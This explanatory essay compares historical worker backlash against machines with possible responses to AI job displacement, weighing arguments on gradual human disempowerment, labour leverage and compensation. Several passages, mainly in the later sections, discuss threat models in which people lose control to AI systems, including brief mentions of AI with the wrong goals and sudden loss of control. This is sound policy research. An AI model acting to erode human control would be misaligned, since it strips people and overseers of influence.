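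Aurich and Dittmar (2023) report in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* that spinners' wages had not risen before the new machine was invented, so the owners were probably reacting to the strike. The machine created lower-paid jobs, and wages for work on the older mules fell.

Inventors had been trying to automate the mule since the 1790s, and the strike probably brought the invention forward. The self-acting mule replaced the spinners slowly. Roberts patented further improvements in 1830, and factories kept using hand mules for fine yarn for decades. The spinners lost pay and control over the work before they lost their jobs, and the men who ran self-acting mules later built one of the strongest unions in Victorian Britain.

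Bruland (1982) and others had argued from historical cases that strikes steered inventors toward machines that would weaken the strikers. To find out whether this was typical, Aurich and Dittmar compared patents with strike reports in *The Times* from 1790 to 1850. Each additional strike report in a year was associated with 1.2% more patents in that industry, or 2.3% more in textiles. After 1824, the association in textiles grew by a further 7.6% per report. Textile patents also shifted toward tasks in which workers had been less organized.

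A business boom could have caused both strikes and patents, but the link remained after the researchers allowed for wages and output. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it tracks patents rather than machines in use. Employers often adopted an invention years after it was patented, or not at all. The results are still good evidence that employers and inventors responded to labor conflict, but they don't show how many jobs the inventions eliminated.

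In the formula $D = D_0/(1+g)$, the loop strength $g$ is negative when resistance speeds displacement. If $D_0$ is 10,000 jobs a year and each job lost provokes resistance that eliminates another fifth of a job, $g$ is −0.2 and displacement rises to 12,500 jobs a year.

### Unions and robots today

Countries with stronger labor institutions tend to use more industrial robots. In *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, Presidente (2022) studied 53 countries from 1993 to 2013 and found that those with higher union membership or stronger legal protection for labor rights later added more robots per worker. The link was strongest in industries such as car making, where firms must buy expensive equipment that has little use elsewhere.

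His explanation is that workers can demand more once a firm has spent money it cannot recover. In his model, the wage is

$$w = \beta\,[\,R - K(1-\sigma)\,],$$

where $R$ is the revenue from one worker's output, $K$ is the cost of the equipment the worker uses, $\sigma$ is the share of that cost the firm would lose if production stopped, and $\beta$ is the workers' bargaining power. Suppose $R$ is $100,000, $K$ is $60,000 and $\beta$ is one-half. If the firm could recover the whole cost of its equipment, the wage would be $20,000 and the firm would keep $20,000. If it could recover only half, the wage would be $35,000 and the firm would keep $5,000. A robot that does the whole job cannot strike, so it becomes more attractive as $\sigma$ or $\beta$ rises.

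Presidente warns that the relationship between strong unions and automation is not necessarily causal. Countries with strong unions may also have had other reasons to automate, such as an aging workforce. By his argument, container terminals should be prime candidates for automation, because an operator cannot move its berths after a strike. But the same union can both give employers a reason to automate and prevent them from doing it, as the case of American dockworkers shows.

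*The robots strike back?* found no conclusive evidence that strikes by themselves predict how many robots employers install. Strikes were associated with more automation in European countries with more liberal labor systems, where law and custom constrain employers less, and with slower adoption in more regulated and cooperative systems. This is possibly because firms in the more regulated systems must negotiate changes with workers, so a strike can delay automation as well as make employers want it more.

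Unions may also protect current members at the expense of future ones. *Unions and Automation Risk* used data on individual workplaces and found that automation could increase hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but not in unionized workplaces. A union can therefore save its members' jobs without raising total employment.

Over time, automation may also weaken the political backlash against it. *Unions and robots*, a study of American congressional districts from 2004 to 2014, found that members of Congress became less likely to vote with unions where robots had spread more, and attributed this to falling union membership. If that is right, workers who wait to organize may have fewer allies when they do.

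### The problem with famous cases

Nine cases are too few to separate four explanations that tend to occur together, and the cases are not independent. Four of them involve English cloth workers within a single generation, and three of those faced the same wartime slump and the same government in 1812.

A more serious problem is that historians noticed most of these cases because people rioted, struck or voted in large numbers. Suppose a new machine reaches 100 towns. In 30 of them, employers drop it after a quiet threat that leaves no record. In another 20, workers riot, and they succeed in keeping the machine out in five of those towns. Workers in the remaining 50 do nothing. A historian who studies only the riots will find that resistance worked in 5 of 20 towns, when it worked in 35 of the 50 where workers resisted.

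The opposite bias, toward successful protests, can also occur because local writers may remember a riot that stopped a machine and forget several that did not. Studying only famous cases also leaves out places where workers lost their jobs without protesting, and researchers need those places as a comparison to judge whether protest made any difference.

Knowing the outcome can also distort the explanations. A historian may infer from a machine's slow spread that it was barely profitable, then cite its low profits to explain why resistance worked. Macdonald's evidence on farm wages and the cost of threshing machines partly avoids this circular reasoning because it doesn't depend on what happened after 1830. The evidence for Wiltshire's gig mills is much thinner.

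For a fairer test, researchers could list every labor-saving device that reached an industry over several decades, use prices and wages at the time to estimate its savings, and only then look for resistance. Port terminals would suit this test because there are few enough to count, and automating one requires permits and large investments, which leave records even when nobody strikes.

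## What the record implies for AI that displaces people across society

The historical cases suggest that backlash could delay AI in some jobs and places. They give less reason to expect that backlash would preserve people's influence over society as a whole. Every group that slowed a machine had leverage over the people who used it, and AI may weaken that leverage as it takes jobs. But no earlier machine threatened most occupations at once, so the reaction could be much stronger than any in the past.

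### Why institutions might stop serving people

People influence institutions explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of people's other influence exists because institutions need them to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces human work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, even if AI improves gradually and never tries to seize power. Losses in one area also speed up losses in others. For example, if AI-run businesses earn most of a country's income, their money can shape its laws and media.

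The paper gives little weight to public resistance. Petr Jedlička notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the paper barely develops a scenario of open conflict and assumes that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution.

In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said he expects politicians to promise to protect jobs but to have no workable way of slowing automation, so they will disappoint voters at election after election. If 30% or 40% of people had no work, they would have time to block roads all day, and he thinks governments would respond by restricting the right to protest in order to survive. Governments would also have less reason to let people move about freely, because fewer people would need to get to work.

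Later work describes another way resistance could weaken. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post, summarizes the causal chain in Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), in which institutions delegate more to AI because people are less efficient. People then lose the skills they no longer use, which makes it harder for them to resist.

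### Replies to the argument

Jedlička's main objection is that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that could slow the process. He expects AI to divide societies into "AI-loyalists," whose income depends on the industry, and movements of people displaced by AI. His historical examples, the Luddites and the Swing riots, show that displaced workers often resist, but he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. A scenario can also include plenty of conflict and still end in disempowerment.

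Displacement doesn't require collusion. In 1811, hosiers competing to undercut their rivals were enough to undo the knitters' agreement. The economist Tyler Cowen's case against expecting AIs to collude therefore doesn't rule out displacement. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control and points out that a lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite in that way. He sees no reason to expect AIs in China and America to collude against humans, and thinks lasting checks and balances are far more likely.

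*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also questions whether institutions today are responsive enough to correct their mistakes, an assumption the framework depends on. The English cases support that doubt. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime when the hosiery trade could not run without knitters, so the need for their labor did not guarantee them good treatment.

Duvenaud would answer that treatment improved later, when countries that educated their citizens and gave them power built stronger armies and economies. A study of the 1831 election found that places near riots elected more supporters of reform, which suggests that fear of unrest also mattered. If governments share power mainly because they need people's work, AI removes that reason. But if the main reason is fear of unrest, people keep some influence for as long as they can cause trouble. Both reasons probably played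 a part in the nineteenth century, and historians have not settled how much each mattered.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson replies that people would have time to understand and respond to a gradual problem, with help from AI. He also thinks that income from AI would go to its owners, so the likelier danger is that a few people would hold most of the power. He guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

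If Davidson is right about who keeps power, displaced workers have less reason to feel reassured about how much time they have. The owners of AI could slow it down but would be benefiting from it, and the people with the strongest reason to slow it would have lost much of their power to do so.

Kulveit (2025) gives a broader answer in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*. When he warns that people will lose economic power, critics reply that the state will redistribute income. When he says that states may stop responding to people, they reply that cultural values and democratic institutions will prevent it. When he says that culture may drift too, they suggest there may be an economic or governance solution. He considers each reply reasonable alone, but argues that all these systems are coming to rely less on people at the same time. He accepts that the argument matters most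 if no sudden loss of control happens first.

### Grievance rises while leverage falls

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the relationship between people and AI as a bargaining game. People have leverage over AI through what they supply, such as labor and chips, and through the losses they can impose. A strike uses both, because workers impose losses by withholding their labor. Strikes therefore lose force as AI learns to do the strikers' work.

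A simple formula shows what this could do to a backlash. Let $x$ be the share of an economy's work that AI has taken over. Suppose grievance grows in proportion to $x$, leverage shrinks in proportion to the work that still needs people, and the loop strength $g$ depends on both:

$$g = x(1-x).$$

At 10% automation, $g$ is 0.09. It peaks at 0.25 when AI does half the work, then falls back to 0.09 at 90%. Although nine times as much work has been automated by then, the backlash prevents no more displacement per job lost than it did at 10%. The scale is invented, but in any model where leverage runs out as grievance grows, backlash will work best for only a limited period.

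Leverage may not decline so smoothly. If AI did 90% of the work at a port but ships still needed a human crane crew, a strike by that crew would stop the port. The crew would keep its leverage until a machine could do its job, then lose it all at once. People would have longer to act than the formula suggests, but fewer and fewer of them would have leverage, and those who did might use it only for themselves. West Coast dockworkers did much the same in 1960, when they secured guarantees for the men already registered.

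People can also keep some leverage after employers stop needing them, as the rick-burning farm laborers of 1830 did.

Bargaining one employer at a time also leaves out the harm that layoffs do to other firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* points out that laid-off workers spend less, and most of that lost spending hurts firms other than their former employer. If one of ten equal firms automates and lays off 100 workers, and each then spends $30,000 a year less on the ten firms' products, the firms together lose $3 million a year, but the one that automated loses only $300,000. Its union can demand severance but cannot charge it for the other $2.7 million. In the paper's model, bargaining would solve the problem only if it fully replaced the displaced workers' income.

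### Other reasons to expect a weaker backlash

Software is easier to relocate than a threshing machine. If a union keeps AI out of an accounting firm in Ohio, clients can send their books to a firm elsewhere. Rules are harder to evade when they apply where customers receive the service, as with the Illinois ban on AI therapy and New York's restrictions on robotaxis. Nurses and drivers are therefore in a better position than people whose work is delivered on a screen.

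Rivalry between countries could discourage governments from slowing AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which most countries agree to limit automation, but the agreements fail because any country that cheats can take the others' markets. Jedlička expects lasting differences between countries because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls companies more tightly. Those differences would also give employers somewhere to relocate.

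Foreign competition does not always overcome resistance to automation. American ports have remained less automated than many foreign ports, and the East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' contract still bans fully automated equipment. But a government may tolerate slow ports much more readily than falling behind a military rival.

Surveillance would mostly weaken sabotage. The Wiltshire shearmen and the Kent rioters relied on darkness and on neighbors who would not give evidence. Cameras and phone records now make it much harder to act unseen, and AI makes those records easy to search. Voters, strikers and people who speak at planning meetings don't need to hide, although a government could use the same tools against them. Jedlička adds that resentment of surveillance could bring more people into a movement.

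People may also have little desire to resist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a scenario in which automation improves their lives at first and opposition seems pointless. In this scenario, one warehouse automates, then a customer service department, then a factory, and by the time anyone sees the pattern, shutting the systems down would wreck the economy. Duvenaud similarly expects a long period of cheaper and better services. Something similar but milder happened during the China shock, when cheap goods benefited most Americans while manufacturing jobs disappeared, partly through reduced hiring. But most American adults in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, which suggests that convenience has not won them over so far.

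### Reasons to expect a stronger backlash

AI could threaten accountants, drivers and programmers at the same time. In 1830, the link between machines and riots was weaker near manufacturing towns, where laborers could find other work. If AI took jobs in most occupations, displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move to, and more people would have a reason to fight back. They might still struggle to agree on a demand, since drivers could want a ban while programmers wanted severance. Job losses from AI may also be more spread out than those from Chinese imports, which could weaken the reaction.

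Jedlička thinks the highly skilled people threatened by AI may organize better than earlier workers did. Skill made little consistent difference in the older cases; the croppers, for example, were skilled and still lost. Education may help more now, because lawsuits, ballot campaigns and lobbying require expertise that breaking machines did not.

Almost none of the farm laborers in 1830 could vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. American voters had that power during the China shock, but waited about 16 years for tariffs that restored few jobs, if any. However, those hurt by imports were a minority. If most voters were losing work, they could elect a government on their own.

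*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists other ways to pressure governments and companies, including protest, civil disobedience, lawsuits, consumer choice and jurors' refusal to convict. None requires a job, and only consumer choice depends much on having money to spend. Unemployed people could not strike, but they could still use most of these methods unless governments restricted their rights, as Duvenaud fears. The paper also warns that AI-based platforms reorganize work faster than workers can organize a response.

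AI also depends on equipment that governments can find. Data centers are large and need local approval. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Threshing machines, by contrast, came from many small workshops. But displaced workers would have leverage over chip factories only through the governments that control them, and restricting new chips would leave the existing ones running.

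Divisions among employers can help workers, as sympathy from small masters seems to have helped the shearmen in Wiltshire. Some leaders of AI companies support slower development, but they worry mainly about future models and could delay those while still selling current ones to employers.

People may even react before AI takes their jobs. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, the point at which AI advances beyond human control. If people believed the technological singularity was near, they might force governments to restrict AI early enough to prevent it. Hollywood's writers showed that a small organized group can act on a forecast. In survey experiments by Zhang and Menon, nearer forecasts of powerful AI hardly changed support for policies, which suggests that the general public is harder to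 move.

The reasons to expect a weaker backlash against AI mostly concern strikes and sabotage, while the reasons to expect a stronger one mostly concern votes, courts and control of equipment. A successful backlash would therefore rely on governments more than earlier ones did. This makes it vulnerable to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which governments have less and less reason to listen to their citizens.

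### Five years or twenty

The effect of backlash also depends on how quickly AI displaces people. Suppose AI could do 100,000 jobs in some sector. On a fast timeline it takes 20,000 a year for five years, and on a slow one 5,000 a year for twenty. As in the earlier lag model, backlash halves annual job losses for four years and then ends.

| Reaction starts at the end of | Jobs already gone, five-year timeline | Job-years gained, five-year timeline | Jobs already gone, twenty-year timeline | Job-years gained, twenty-year timeline |
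|---|---|---|---|---|
| year 1 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 5,000 | 180,000 |
| year 3 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 160,000 |
| year 16 | 100,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 30,000 |

If a reaction starts in year 3 instead of year 1, it loses two-thirds of its benefit on the five-year timeline but only a ninth on the twenty-year one. A reaction as slow as the China tariffs would start 11 years after the last job had disappeared on the five-year timeline. On the twenty-year timeline, it would start after four-fifths of the jobs had disappeared, but it would still save some of the rest.

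Faster losses might provoke a faster reaction. Suppose people start to organize once a tenth of the jobs have gone, then need two years to win a contract or a law. They would win it after two and a half years on the fast timeline and four years on the slow one. Even so, half the jobs would be gone by then on the fast timeline, compared with a fifth on the slow one. The gain would be 60,000 job-years on the fast timeline and 150,000 on the slow one.

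Some parts of the lag cannot shrink much because they depend on fixed dates. Hollywood's actors cannot strike over a new use of AI until their contract expires in June 2030. If AI began replacing actors in January 2027 on the five-year timeline, by June 2030 it would have taken 70% of the jobs it could take, apart from any the contract protects.

On a five-year timeline, people would therefore have to rely mostly on existing powers, such as current contracts, planning rules and laws that let a president act alone. Twenty years would leave time to build unions and elect several governments. But slow losses are easier to overlook, especially when employers stop hiring, so a longer timeline could also delay the response.

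Both timelines imply much faster job loss than Goldman Sachs estimated for the year to April 2026, which was a net loss of just over 0.1% of American jobs.

### Losing influence without losing jobs

The historical cases are mostly about work, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if AI took over decisions in government or produced most of what people read and watch.

Unlike a worker who loses a job, someone whose representative relies on AI advice may notice nothing, or may be pleased. Duvenaud expects politicians gradually to become "passthroughs" for systems such as ChatGPT, and thinks voters will feel better represented in the short run. The backlash loop would then stop near its start, because people would lose influence without feeling aggrieved. Davidson replies that it would be good to hand decisions to AI that is more competent than politicians and serves people's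 interests. But if voters could no longer tell whether AI was serving their interests, they would not know when to object.

Culture is similar. Davidson accepts that AI will probably produce most cultural material but argues that people will still decide what to consume as long as they have money. That gives audiences some control, as when complaints led Amazon to withdraw its AI dubs. They have less control if AI also shapes what they want. Jedlička describes a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who are attached to AI companions may oppose the backlash if it threatens to restrict those companions.

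Some people have resisted AI's influence where jobs were not the main issue. Parents sued Character.AI before it restricted teenagers' use, and Hollywood's directors won control over AI-generated footage. In both cases somebody could point to a particular harm or loss of authority. A gradual shift in who writes laws or shapes public opinion would be harder to identify, and none of the historical cases shows whether people would resist it.

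### Compensation and influence

Paying displaced people would reduce hardship but could also weaken the backlash. In the formula $D = D_0/(1+g)$, suppose an industry would lose 10,000 jobs a year without a backlash ($D_0$). If the loop strength $g$ is 0.25, it loses 8,000. If generous payments calm protest enough to lower $g$ to 0.1, it loses about 9,090. Everyone may be better off financially, even though displacement is faster. If employers fund the payments, automation costs them more, which lowers $D_0$ and offsets some of the increase in job losses.

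Payments may not calm protest. Gingrich found no sign that generous welfare had moderated the political backlash to earlier technology. But West Coast dockworkers went from resisting machines to demanding more of them once their income was secure. A guarantee tied to a particular job may reassure people more than general welfare does.

The dockworkers could also defend their guarantee by striking, because shipping still depended on their work. People who no longer work would depend on the government's willingness to keep paying them. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, compares this with countries that rely on oil revenue. A government funded by oil has less reason to look after its citizens than one that taxes their wages, and the same could become true of one funded by taxes on AI. The paper therefore urges governments to pass such a tax while they still have a reason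 to look after their citizens.

The paper exaggerates when it says that most citizens of such countries, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in how the country is run. Norway is an encouraging exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which supports the advice to act early. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so Norway does not show what happens when a government no longer needs its people's labor.

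*How to Count AIs* suggests concentrating redistribution on people who lose their jobs to automation. That would cost less than paying everyone, but it would leave a smaller group to defend the payments. Trade Adjustment Assistance had this weakness, and Congress let it lapse for new applicants while the tariffs on China continued. Universal payments would have more defenders, but Duvenaud worries that groups would fight over their shares. If the total were fixed, each group could gain only at the others' expense, so people would have a reason to want their neighbors to have less political power. He concedes that they would not have this reason if they could persuade the government to increase the total.

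Shares in AI companies could give people more security than an annual payment, because a government would have to take away property to stop the income. But shareholders would still need courts to protect them, and small shareholders seldom control a company. To preserve people's influence as well as their income, compensation would have to include rights they could enforce without striking, such as votes on how companies use AI.

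### What to record about a backlash loop

A map of how AI could change society should show strikes, votes, permit fights and sabotage as separate feedback loops, because AI affects each of them differently. For each loop, it should show whether the loop slows displacement or speeds it up, how long the effect takes, how strong it is, and what its strength depends on.

| Loop | Sign | Lag on record | Strength | Depends on |
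|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Balancing, but reinforcing if employers automate to escape them | Under a year in Hollywood | Some background work saved; otherwise unknown | Work that AI cannot do; a contract that also binds rivals |
| Votes and laws | Balancing only if the law restricts the cause | About 16 years for tariffs on China | Little or none for the 2018 tariffs | Whom voters blame; freedom to vote and protest |
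| Permit fights | Balancing if scarce computing slows job losses | Unknown, since jobs are seldom the main motive | No effect on jobs measured | Local approval; few alternative sites |
| Riots and sabotage | Balancing, but reinforcing if the state responds by restricting rights | From almost none to about 20 years | Several years' delay at best | Secrecy; machines that barely pay |

Any estimate of how much backlash slows displacement should be a range, with a note on how it changes as displacement grows. A single number from 2026 would be misleading if workers later lose their leverage or most voters turn against AI. The range for strikes should include negative values, because strikes can hasten a machine's arrival, as they did with the self-acting mule.

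The map also needs to show what each loop slows. A loop that delays data centers should count as saving jobs only if somebody has measured the connection. Influence should be tracked separately, since a loop that saves jobs may not preserve it. A mapper could record how often officials overrule AI advice, whether governments still change policy after losing a vote or facing a protest, and how much government revenue comes from people's wages.
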